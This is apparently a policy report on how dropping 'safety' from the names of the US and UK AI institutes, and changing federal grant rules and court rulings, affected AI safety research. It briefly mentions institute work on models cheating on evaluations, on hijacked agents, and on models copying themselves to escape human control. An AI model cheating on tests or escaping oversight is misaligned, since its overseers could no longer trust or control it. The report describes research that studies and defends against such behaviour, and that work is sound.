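The closest thing to a baseline is *Trust Issues*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, of awards from NSF's computing directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. FAS used a broad keyword search to find about 1,000 awards a year, then read the titles and abstracts of 100 chosen at random from each year. It sorted the projects by aim and set aside those that were not about AI. It did not count a project as fairness research just because the team promised to recruit under-represented researchers, a distinction that a keyword search could not have made.

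Work on trustworthy AI received about 10–15% of the directorate's AI money each year. Robustness and safety together received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. The share for privacy research grew from under 1% to over 6%, but the total share for trustworthy AI showed no clear trend.

Federal officials had emphasised trustworthy AI in national strategies since 2016, and FAS found that this emphasis had grown. The lack of a trend in the share therefore suggests that official vocabulary does not have a strong effect by itself. But the samples were small enough to hide a moderate rise, and some of the strongest official language came only in 2023.

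Researchers would learn little about fairness by repeating the exercise for 2025 and 2026. If fairness makes up 2% of AI awards, a random sample of 100 would contain about two fairness awards on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a drop by half, researchers would need a sample of about 2,300 AI awards from each period, which is more than the directorate makes in two years.

### Who else pays for AI safety research

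Federal wording may affect AI safety research less than health research, because AI companies and philanthropies pay for much of the work on AI safety. Most of the health researchers Kempner surveyed went back to NIH because no other funder gave large enough grants. An AI safety researcher can often apply to a foundation, join a company or run a cheap experiment on a small model. Philanthropies also helped pay for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and Amazon added to the awards listed in NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

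There seems to be no current figure for the federal share of AI safety funding. NSF says it invests more than $700 million a year in AI. If 6% of that still went to robustness and safety, that would be about $42 million, but the percentage is several years old, covers only one directorate, and includes work that many people would not call AI safety. To calculate the federal share, we would also need to know what companies spend, and they rarely separate safety research from the rest of product development.

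Private money is probably least helpful for the subjects that NSF has rejected. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues report that the Spencer Foundation, which funds education research, received five times as many proposals after the federal cuts. Myers notes that the social media companies that once supported research on harmful content have cut back on moderating it. Researchers who study AI control, by contrast, may be able to seek funding from both private funders and AI Forge.

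Private funders have preferred vocabularies too. Applicants to the programme that Open Philanthropy supported had to frame their proposals in terms of "safety guarantees". Eight leading AI companies helped to choose the AI Forge challenges, and DARPA tells companies that the programme lets them "align with U.S. policy priorities". The federation that studied NSF's awards recommended that every applicant for AI funding explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and that reviewers favour such work. If NSF had agreed, "trustworthy" would have spread through proposals whether or not the research changed. The main difference between private and government funding is that an applicant can choose among several private funders with different preferences, while a team with an NSF award can lose it if the government's preferences change halfway through.

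### A study that could settle the question

A better study would follow researchers instead of sampling awards. It could begin with a few hundred people who worked on fairness, misinformation, control, robustness or AI security before 2025, and match those who relied on federal money with others who worked on the same subject but had private or foreign funding. The steps would be:

1. Collect each person's proposals from 2022 onwards, including those that funders declined or returned, along with the award abstracts and later papers. Qian and colleagues obtained declined proposals from two universities, so this is feasible.
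2. Remove dates, funders' names, statements of purpose and labels such as "AI safety" or "mission assurance", leaving the question, method and data.
3. Have two experts read each person's earlier and later projects without knowing who paid for them. They would judge whether the same result could answer both questions, which is the test for relabelling.
4. Look for projects that people planned but never proposed, using dated records such as requests for computing time, because memories of such decisions are unreliable.
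5. Compare the change among federally funded researchers with the change among the others, separately for each subject.

The comparison with privately funded researchers matters because AI has changed so quickly that many researchers would have moved to new questions after 2024 under any government. The comparison would be imperfect, since privately funded researchers who hope for federal grants may also censor themselves.

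Two further precautions come from the NIH study by Xie and colleagues, who checked their results without universities that the government had punished as a whole and separated training awards from research awards. NIH seemed unusually likely to end awards that named students, but 73% of these were for training, and the termination rate among the rest was only 6.7%. Results for AI literacy projects could be misleading in the same way if NSF cut education awards in general.

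Only NSF holds all of its declined proposals. In October 2026 NSF announced an Office of Metascience to study how scientists respond to new ways of reviewing and funding research, and promised to share the findings. The office could run this study or give outsiders the data, though it would have an obvious stake in the result.

NSF is also changing how it chooses projects, which will make awards from 2026 onwards harder to compare with earlier ones. Under the plan in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a single reviewer may be able to rescue a proposal that the rest of a panel would reject. Stone, who is running the agency, also promises that when NSF directs research it will "specify the objective, never the method". This protects scientists' choice of method, but using an old method for a new objective is often a topic shift, so the readers in the proposed study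 would have to compare the research questions as well as the experiments.

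## What have the US and UK AI safety institutes done differently since they were renamed?

The US and UK institutes test AI models and publish research themselves, so their output before and after the renaming can be compared without relying on grant abstracts. The UK removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the US did the same in June. The UK institute has since put more money into AI safety in the narrow sense. The US institute has kept testing American models but has published little about them.

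### What the US institute continued and added

Before it was renamed, the US institute tested a model jointly with the UK institute before its release, published draft guidance on misuse, and helped launch an international network of similar bodies, according to an older list of NIST announcements. The table compares this work with work done after June 2025.

| Work | As the AI Safety Institute | Since June 2025 | Kind of change |
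|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of American models before release | Some results published | More tests, with almost no published results | Same research, less public |
| Weapons and cyber risks | Draft guidance on misuse, and a government taskforce | A larger taskforce, and draft guidance on "SI-driven uplift" | Mostly relabelling |
| AI agents | A technical post on hijacked agents | A standards initiative and research on attacks | Expansion |
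| Chinese models | No published evaluations | A series of published evaluations | Topic shift |
| International network | "AI Safety Institutes" | "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science" | At least partly relabelling |

The US institute has expanded its testing of AI models before release. It said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. That month it also signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The institute kept the same name as policy moved back towards safety testing.

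National security work also continued. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce of experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. NIST writes that the taskforce has kept expanding since the renaming.

CAISI's clearest addition is a series of evaluations of Chinese models. It evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. It found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All the evaluations of a particular developer's model that NIST lists since the renaming are of Chinese models.

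Many of the tests measure skills such as hacking and software engineering, so they would suit a model from any country. But the published results now mainly compare foreign models with American ones, as in the finding that Kimi K2 Thinking trails its American rivals. That comparison doesn't show whether an unreleased American model could help a terrorist. The public evaluations have therefore changed topic, though the unpublished tests probably haven't.

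The institute's work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, predates the renaming. In January 2025, before Trump took office, it published a technical post on how attackers can hijack agents. After the renaming, it added an initiative on standards for agents, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers competitions in which participants try to attack agents.

The same blog discusses how models cheat on evaluations, which is close to what the invented team from the first section wants to study. The institute built tools that search records of a model's behaviour for this cheating. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still the institute's head of AI safety in July 2026, although the institute no longer had "safety" in its name.

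Some guidance changed vocabulary only after the September 2026 order. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented plans for responding when AI systems fail. The institute later published key practices for "Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The two documents differ in more than vocabulary, because the second has a narrower subject, AI training and testing, but that subject didn't require the term "Super Intelligence".

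The draft on "SI-driven uplift" is a similar case. "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using AI, for example when they try to make a pathogen. The institute was already working on misuse in 2024. Earlier guides in the series, such as CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, had numbers beginning "NIST AI 800". The uplift draft is numbered SP 2400-801, so the number no longer includes "AI" either.

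NIST has also applied the new names retroactively. It writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* that CAISI founded the network in November 2024, seven months before any organisation was called CAISI. The network now publishes on measuring AI capabilities, which was always part of evaluating safety, though its new name no longer mentions safety as the reason for measuring them.

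### The publishing halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while officials implemented a new executive order. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The institute could still test models internally and share results with other agencies.

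Officials worried that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The new order, Executive Order 14409, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. In a letter to the White House, Budd (2026) noted that the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on what a model can attack may also help attackers. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

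Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted the security concerns but asked the White House to let the institute publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed to the institute's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which warn American businesses about products they might otherwise adopt. A general ban on publication would have hindered the administration's campaign against Chinese AI.

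The institute resumed publishing on Chinese models within weeks. NIST lists an evaluation of GLM-5.2, which its developer released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. An evaluation of GLM-5.3 and the two documents that use "Super Intelligence" came later. The Associated Press's statement in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

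The institute doesn't publish its assessments of American models individually. The joint report on Kimi K3, for example, gives detailed scores for the Chinese model, which completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network and never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on a set of 41 software flaws. The report also states that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed 28.5 steps on average and achieved that break-in on 20 of the 41 flaws, but it doesn't specify which American model achieved which result.

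The halt may have changed the public record less than the headlines implied, because the institute was already keeping most of its results private. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's lists include only a handful. Even before the halt, those lists had included no evaluation of a named American developer's model since the June 2025 renaming. Reports on American models may have been awaiting publication in June 2026, but nobody outside the government can count them.

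The latest published evaluations seem to have stopped covering propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). The assessment of Kimi K3 was about cyberattacks and was labelled preliminary, so later work on that model may cover these topics. If the omission is deliberate, the US institute has abandoned a topic that official policy still endorses. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study whether Chinese models repeat party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results.

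The halt came about a year after the June 2025 renaming, so the new name is unlikely to have caused it. A government institute can stop publishing the day an official tells it to, whereas university research can take years to respond to a change. In that year, the US institute issued evaluations and several technical guides under its new name. The order to pause also followed more immediate causes, since new models had alarmed officials and an executive order gave classified testing to other agencies.

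Removing "safety" from the institute's name may have reduced criticism when it stopped its reports. But the halt fits badly with the reasons Lutnick gave for the renaming, since he had complained that others used national security as a cover for censorship. The secrecy also extended beyond the institute. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to hand over key documents about the framework despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Officials would probably have wanted the same secrecy if the institute had kept its old name.

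### Leadership, money and the White House

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, described a small institute with no permanent leader. The administration had hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in April, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

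*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House ousted him. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of the institute.

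The US institute receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Transformer reported that the UK institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios are roughly compatible because Transformer counted about $15 million for the US institute this year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Both imply a UK budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

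Money can't explain much of the change since 2025, though, because the institute's budget was already small when "safety" was still in its name. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 spending law. The small budget explains why the institute has no large programme of outside grants and why a few departures can hurt it. But publishing the results of a model test it has already run takes little extra money.

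Control of the institute has changed much more than its budget. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, said that around April Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, to help run the institute. That was about two months before the publishing halt. By October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House to report to the same two men. In November the Associated Press described the reporting arrangement as informal, citing two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

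Critics fear that the institute will lose its independence under the arrangement. Appointees who want good relations with some or all AI companies could soften or withhold an unwelcome finding. They have already shown that they can stop reports, and the removal of Burns suggests that they care about where a researcher used to work. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department also took down its web page about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May and did not explain why.

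The opposite reading is that powerful people have been ignoring the institute, so it needs to be closer to them. In 2026, the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the institute had apparently tested the model in question days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do, but rival advisers drove the decision and the test results had little influence on it. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Supporters quoted by the Associated Press hoped the move might also bring more funding.

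Both readings may be right, since an institute can gain influence inside government and lose the freedom to contradict it in public. So far the evidence for the loss is stronger, because the halt has happened, while no published decision can be traced to the institute's new access. Access through particular officials is also fragile. Cairncross left his post in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*), within weeks of the plan to have the institute's officials report to him.

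Members of Congress from both parties questioned the halt. The Associated Press dated Congress's questions to August, when Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick, but Budd, a Republican, had written seven weeks earlier. Both asked for publication, so this was not simply a dispute between supporters and opponents of AI safety. OpenAI had also called for a stronger institute. Bills to establish the institute in law might limit the White House's control over it, but none has passed.

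### What the UK institute dropped and what it funded

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

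Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". That was nearly true, because bias had never been its main subject. But in early 2024 the institute reported on tests of bias in the career advice that language models gave to different people. Such a study would be unlikely to qualify as security research, since the harm needs no attacker and biased career advice is not a catastrophe. The announcement meant that a minister had decided to abandon this small part of the institute's work.

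The exclusion was narrower than it sounded. In December 2025, *Science* published a study by researchers from the institute and several universities in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study is about how AI might influence political debate, though the institute would not describe it as work on freedom of speech. A team that had worked on political bias in chatbots would have had to change topics, but could have used much of the same equipment.

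The UK institute continued its cyber testing after the renaming, and its new name describes that work better than the old one did. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the institute found that the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could do before April 2025. The model was also the first to complete the simulated network attack later used on Kimi K3, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

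The UK institute published scores for two named American models on a test for which the joint report with the US institute gave only an average for American models. The joint report was about a Chinese model, so it may have used an average just to keep the comparison simple. Still, Transformer found the same contrast in documents that companies publish about their own models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found but none from the US institute.

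The UK institute, which kept the initials AISI when "Safety" became "Security", also tests models that anyone can download. In July 2026, it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, along with similar internal tests from 2025. It planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once Moonshot released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Both institutes have examined Chinese models, but the UK institute did so as an extension of its general cyber testing.

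The UK institute's most important change may be its spending on alignment, which its new name does not suggest. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had awarded its first 60 grants. That is more than $30 million, over twice the US institute's annual budget, although the UK fund covers several years and includes money from partners.

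Those partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Their support makes the fund less dependent on ministers but creates a different conflict of interest, particularly if a grant-holder's results embarrass one of the companies. The institute can reduce that risk by choosing the projects itself.

Alignment research doesn't fit well under "security", because much of it concerns systems that go wrong without any adversary, a danger that the US institute's 2025 mission left out. The UK institute has also tested whether models can copy themselves onto other computers, which would matter if a model escaped human control. It became one of the larger funders of work on such subjects shortly after February 2025, but a researcher who judged it only by its name that month might have concluded that it was leaving them and applied elsewhere.

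The renaming probably did not cause this growth either. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, had joined the institute as research director in 2024, so it had the expertise to run such a fund before Kyle changed its name. The word "security" may have made the budget easier to defend to ministers, but the public record offers no way to test that.

### Why the two institutes diverged

Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in the first half of 2025, and both justified the change partly on national security grounds. Since then, the UK institute has expanded its public work on alignment, while the US institute has become more secretive about American models. If losing the word had a strong effect by itself, the two should have changed in similar ways. This compares only two institutes, in countries that differ in many other respects, but it is evidence against any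 simple claim that a new name determines the research.

Their budgets and staff explain part of the difference. The UK institute can fund dozens of outside teams and still have enough people to publish detailed tests, whereas the US institute has to choose between the two. The Action Plan's instruction to study Chinese models and the White House's control over publication better explain why the US institute completed more than 40 evaluations but published so few, and why its public series covers only Chinese models. Limited resources would instead lead an institute to do fewer evaluations.

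An institute can be close to politicians without being controlled by them. The UK institute has always been part of a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These links have not stopped it from publishing on American models, and Transformer suggests they have helped it influence other parts of government. This supports the more hopeful reading of the US institute's move to the White House, but only if the officials there also let it publish.

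Transformer is not a neutral source on this comparison, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds a good deal of AI safety research. But its central claim about the companies' documents is easy to check, and the UK institute's published scores support it.

Stanciuc called the American renaming "more than cosmetic". The institute's public priorities did change, but its laboratory work changed much less, and tests for dangerous capabilities continued through two changes of name. The British renaming was closer to cosmetic, except for those who studied bias. A minister decided to drop their subject and announced this together with the new name. A later minister could remove alignment just as quickly, with or without another renaming.

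## May a government choose the words of the research it pays for?

When a British minister announced that the UK institute would no longer focus on bias, he was setting the priorities of a government body. Choosing how outside researchers describe their work is more contentious. American judges have ruled on parts of this question since 2025, but much of the dispute is about what is fair and sensible, not what is legal.

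### Why a government might be entitled to choose

Research grants come from taxes, and voters elect a government partly to decide how to spend that money. Scientists can judge which of two heart disease studies is better designed, but they have no special authority to decide how much a country should spend on heart disease and how much on AI. Someone has to put that decision in writing, so every call for proposals favours some words over others. A call for work on "AI control" helps researchers who can honestly describe their work that way.

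*Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a grant rule proposed by the Office of Management and Budget, makes a version of this argument. Congress has blocked the rule until 11 December. It says the budget office has helped "every modern President" build their priorities into grant policy, and traces this role back to 1958. It also argues that from 2021 to 2024 agencies attached to grants "ideological terms and conditions" that had little to do with the purpose of the money.

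The Energy Department had such a condition under President Biden. From fiscal year 2023, its Office of Science, a major funder of physics, required research applicants to submit a plan for Promoting Inclusive and Equitable Research. Even if their research topic was unrelated to equity, applicants had to explain how they would promote equity and inclusion in the project, for instance through recruitment and mentoring. Reviewers took the plan into account.

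Some scientists objected that requirements like this one politicised funding. In *Politicizing science funding undermines public trust in science, academic freedom, and the unbiased generation of knowledge* (2024), Efimov, Flier and colleagues argued that such requirements diverted money from research to promoting an ideology. The department dropped the plans in January 2025, soon after Trump returned to office.

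The complaint about add-on conditions did not come only from conservatives. The budget office cites the liberal columnist Ezra Klein, who criticised Biden-era programmes for pursuing too many goals at once. The office's evidence about science is weaker. It writes that the Cruz report found over 10% of "over three thousand grants" questionable, but those were only the grants that Cruz's staff had flagged from a larger sample.

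The Energy Department's plans show that government funders favoured certain language before the Trump administration did, but that precedent doesn't justify the practice. Anyone who disliked the plans for distracting from the science has the same reason to object to requiring that an award "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". The budget office says its rule would reduce the burden on applicants. Applicants save time if they no longer have to write about diversity, but they lose some of it if they have to guess which words officials will search for.

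### Why researchers object

Elizabeth Ginexi managed grants at the NIH for 22 years before leaving in April 2025. In her testimony to a House committee, *Statement of Dr. Elizabeth Ginexi, Ph.D* (Ginexi, 2026), she argued that scientists should make scientific judgements, "insulated from political direction". She attached a New England Journal of Medicine editorial that compared the proposed rule to the Soviet Union's support for Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and whose influence contributed to years of poor harvests.

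That comparison is exaggerated, because Soviet officials suppressed the teaching and practice of genetics, while an American scientist who loses a federal grant can still publish and look for money elsewhere. The editors are more convincing about the practical harm. A cancer trial may take three or four years, and patients will already be taking the drug if an appointee stops the money in the fourth year. Ginexi cites a count of 383 clinical trials, with more than 74,000 patients, that had lost NIH funding by late 2025.

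The editors accept that Congress and NIH's leaders can steer research by changing budgets or inviting applications on a subject. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether politicians may also pick individual projects.

Peer reviewers are biased about some subjects too. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute, called in 2020 for an investigation into whether Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory. Chan told NPR that her call led to a "huge backlash", including from American scientists, and possibly to professional interference. Leaving every decision to reviewers would protect applicants from politicians but not from the prejudices of their own field.

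A second objection is that vague rules lead people to avoid more words than the rules forbid. The White House told NPR that it had not made a list of banned words and that agencies were responsible for interpreting the president's orders. One environmental researcher whose employer receives federal money had been advised to avoid "sustainable" and "sustainability" as well as "climate change". With a published list, the employer would at least have known which words were still acceptable.

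The public also loses track of what it pays for. This should worry supporters of closer oversight most of all, since the budget office argues that taxpayers "have a right to know the projects that their tax dollars are supporting". NIH's screening worked against that aim by causing funded projects to disappear from the agency's count of minority health research.

### Required statements, forbidden words and closed topics

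Some of these three kinds of control are more objectionable than others. If a funder required an equity plan from the hypothetical team that wants tests that models cannot game, the team would lose a few days and then run the same experiments. The requirement would be public in the call for proposals, so critics could challenge it. Requiring a statement of belief is worse than requiring a plan. The team can promise to advertise a job widely whatever its members think about equity, but if it had to declare that America should dominate AI, some members might have to lie or give up the grant.

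Forbidding a word can be almost harmless if the funder publishes the rule and the word has a good synonym, as when newspapers and journals forbid words in their style guides. A secret list of forbidden words is worse than a required plan because the public can't debate it. When a word has no good synonym, forbidding it can close a topic to research while letting officials deny that they closed it.

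Closing a topic harms science the most, because no rewording will save the project. It can still be the most legitimate of the three if a government announces its decision in advance and applies it to everyone. When President Bush limited stem-cell funding in 2001, critics knew what he had refused to pay for, and donors and states could fund some of it themselves. If officials instead end a grant halfway through because they dislike the researcher's opinions, the research suffers the same harm and the researcher gets no warning.

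The form of control therefore matters less than whether it is public, whether it applies to work already under way, and whether officials object to a subject or to an opinion. US courts give particular weight to this last distinction.

### What the Supreme Court has allowed and forbidden

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing or suppressing speech it dislikes, but the government has more freedom when it spends money. Under the *government speech* doctrine, it may choose its own message, including when it pays private people to deliver it. A health department that pays for advertisements against smoking does not have to pay for advertisements in favour of it. The doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions* limits this freedom by forbidding the government to offer a benefit on terms that make people give up a constitutional right.

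In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred staff at federally funded family planning clinics from advising patients about abortion, or referring them for one, within the funded project. The Court reasoned that the government may pay for one activity and not another, and that the clinics could still discuss abortion in separate work with other money. It also warned that the government has less power to use vague or overly broad funding conditions to control speech at universities, because they are traditionally places of free expression. The Court did not need this remark to decide the case, so later courts have some freedom to disregard it.

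In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), performance artists challenged a law that told the endowment to consider "general standards of decency" when it awarded grants. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It acknowledged that artists might change their work to suit the criteria, but considered vague wording a less serious problem when the government is funding art than when it is punishing people. The Court left open a challenge by an artist who could show that officials had refused a particular grant to penalise a viewpoint.

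The government lost the 2013 case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. Congress had required organisations to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution if they received money to fight HIV abroad. The Court accepted that Congress could control how they spent the money, but ruled that Congress could not make them profess the government's view as their own, because this would affect what they said outside the funded programme.

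By this reasoning, the Energy Department's requirement that applicants submit equity plans would probably have survived a free speech challenge, because the plans described how applicants would run the funded project. A court would probably have struck down a requirement that every physicist publicly endorse the department's views on equity.

### The rulings on cancelled grants

In June 2025, Judge William Young in Massachusetts ruled against NIH's cancellation of hundreds of grants. Waldman (2025) reports in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* that Young called the cancellations "void and illegal" and said they discriminated by race and against LGBTQ people. According to SCOTUSblog, Young accepted that a new administration may make "even unpopular or unwise changes". But he found that NIH had acted arbitrarily, and federal law requires agencies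 to have good reasons for such decisions.

The Supreme Court then split the case. Ordinary federal courts could review NIH's directives, but researchers who wanted their grant money back had to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. Four justices would have left Young's whole judgment in force and four would have suspended all of it, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose position no other justice shared, decided the outcome, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling*.

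The Court of Federal Claims is a poor substitute for many researchers. It generally awards money and does not order an agency to restore a project. The university is usually the legal party to a grant, so a scientist who sues without the university may not be able to use that court.

Researchers at the University of California had more success by relying on the First Amendment. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered three agencies, including NSF, to restore cancelled grants. Some researchers had lost their funding for what the judge called "researching blacklisted DEI topics".

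In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that part of the order in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). The three judges reasoned that NSF may close a whole programme, but may not keep it open and remove the researchers whose views officials dislike. They rejected the government's argument that every grant was a "program" it could stop funding, and its argument that the rule against viewpoint discrimination does not apply when applicants compete for grants.

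The judges had to decide whether DEI is a subject or an opinion. They called the term "inherently directional" because it conveys the view that excluding disadvantaged groups is undesirable. NSF had used keywords to pick out grants to cancel, and the government did not dispute that the cancellations were based on perceived views about DEI or environmental justice.

The same judges ruled against researchers who complained only that they had received a form letter with no specific explanation. That complaint probably belonged in the contract court. As a result, researchers may find it easier to reverse a cancellation made for ideological reasons than one made carelessly.

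On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). It gave no reasons, and no justice publicly dissented, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but does not endorse it. In that preliminary decision, the Ninth Circuit found that the cancellations "likely" violated the First Amendment, and the decision protects only University of California researchers. Their lawyers asked for a final ruling in July, when they also announced a settlement in principle with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to Chambers' *UC Researcher Plaintiffs File for Class Certification and Summary Judgment*.

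Winning in court does not always bring the money back. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) describes an August ruling in which judges stopped the EPA and other agencies from freezing grants en masse but said the court could not force the agencies to pay out the grants.

### The oversight order and the proposed rule

Executive Order 14332 gave political appointees their role in grants in August 2025, and a later president could cancel it with a signature. The budget office's proposed rule would be harder to undo because it would turn government-wide grant guidance into binding regulation, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. To repeal a regulation, a new administration normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments.

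The rule would have senior appointees or their designees check every competitive award against the president's priorities. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, warns in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that an appointee could cite those priorities when the real reason for a decision was dislike of the applicant. It also points to reports that the administration considered giving a committee of appointees a veto over NIH grants. Vergano writes in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (2026) that the rule would make grant review opaque, which would also make such a motive harder to prove. According to Ginexi, appointees could end an NIH grant at any time without cause.

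The budget office's examples of waste include "AI-powered social media censorship tools," alongside studies that other scientists could not reproduce and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. A researcher who builds software to detect false claims could reasonably worry that the office would consider it a censorship tool.

The proposal drew almost half a million responses, and opponents have threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). If Congress lets the block expire, judges might uphold the rule as written, as they did the decency standard in *Finley*, but strike down particular decisions officials make under it. Researchers would then have to challenge those decisions grant by grant.

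### How the law applies to AI research

Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in their own documents, is the easiest case. The government is speaking for itself, so a scientist who finds the term misleading has no constitutional right to make NSF use a different term on its website.

California's order has the same kind of authority. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the federal order. It directs state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", as Giella reports. *Typos and anger* (Combs, 2026) covered Newsom's opposition the next day. A team in Los Angeles may now read about "SI" in a federal call and "AI" in a state one. California's order provides no research money, so its main benefit to researchers may be that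 state records stay searchable under the older term.

The NIST consortium's agreements are contracts that partners may decline, but that alone does not make every condition in them lawful. The organisations in the 2013 case could also have declined the HIV money, and the Supreme Court still struck down the condition attached to it. How far a condition reaches matters more. NIST requires members to describe the consortium in set words, which is probably lawful because it concerns the joint project. If NIST told members to stop writing "AI safety" in their own research papers, the condition would be much more like the one the Court struck down.

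A screen on proposals is the most legally doubtful of the three. If NSF stopped funding AI safety research altogether, that would probably be a lawful choice of subject. Its legal position would be much weaker if it kept funding the subject but rejected every team that thought AI might escape human control. "AI safety" is harder to classify than DEI. Government lawyers could argue that it names a field, as "road safety" does. A researcher could reply that officials treat the phrase as the opinion that AI is dangerous and needs restraint. "AI fairness" is closer to the terms that the Ninth Circuit called directional.

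Either way, applicants would find it difficult to prove that an agency rejected them over their wording. The researchers in *Thakur* already had grants, and the government did not dispute why it had cancelled them. Agencies turn down most new proposals, so an official who rejected one for using the phrase "AI safety" could usually cite a critical review or a tight budget instead. Applicants who delete the phrase before applying have no rejection over it to challenge.

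## How could an AI safety institute keep its research agenda when the official words change?

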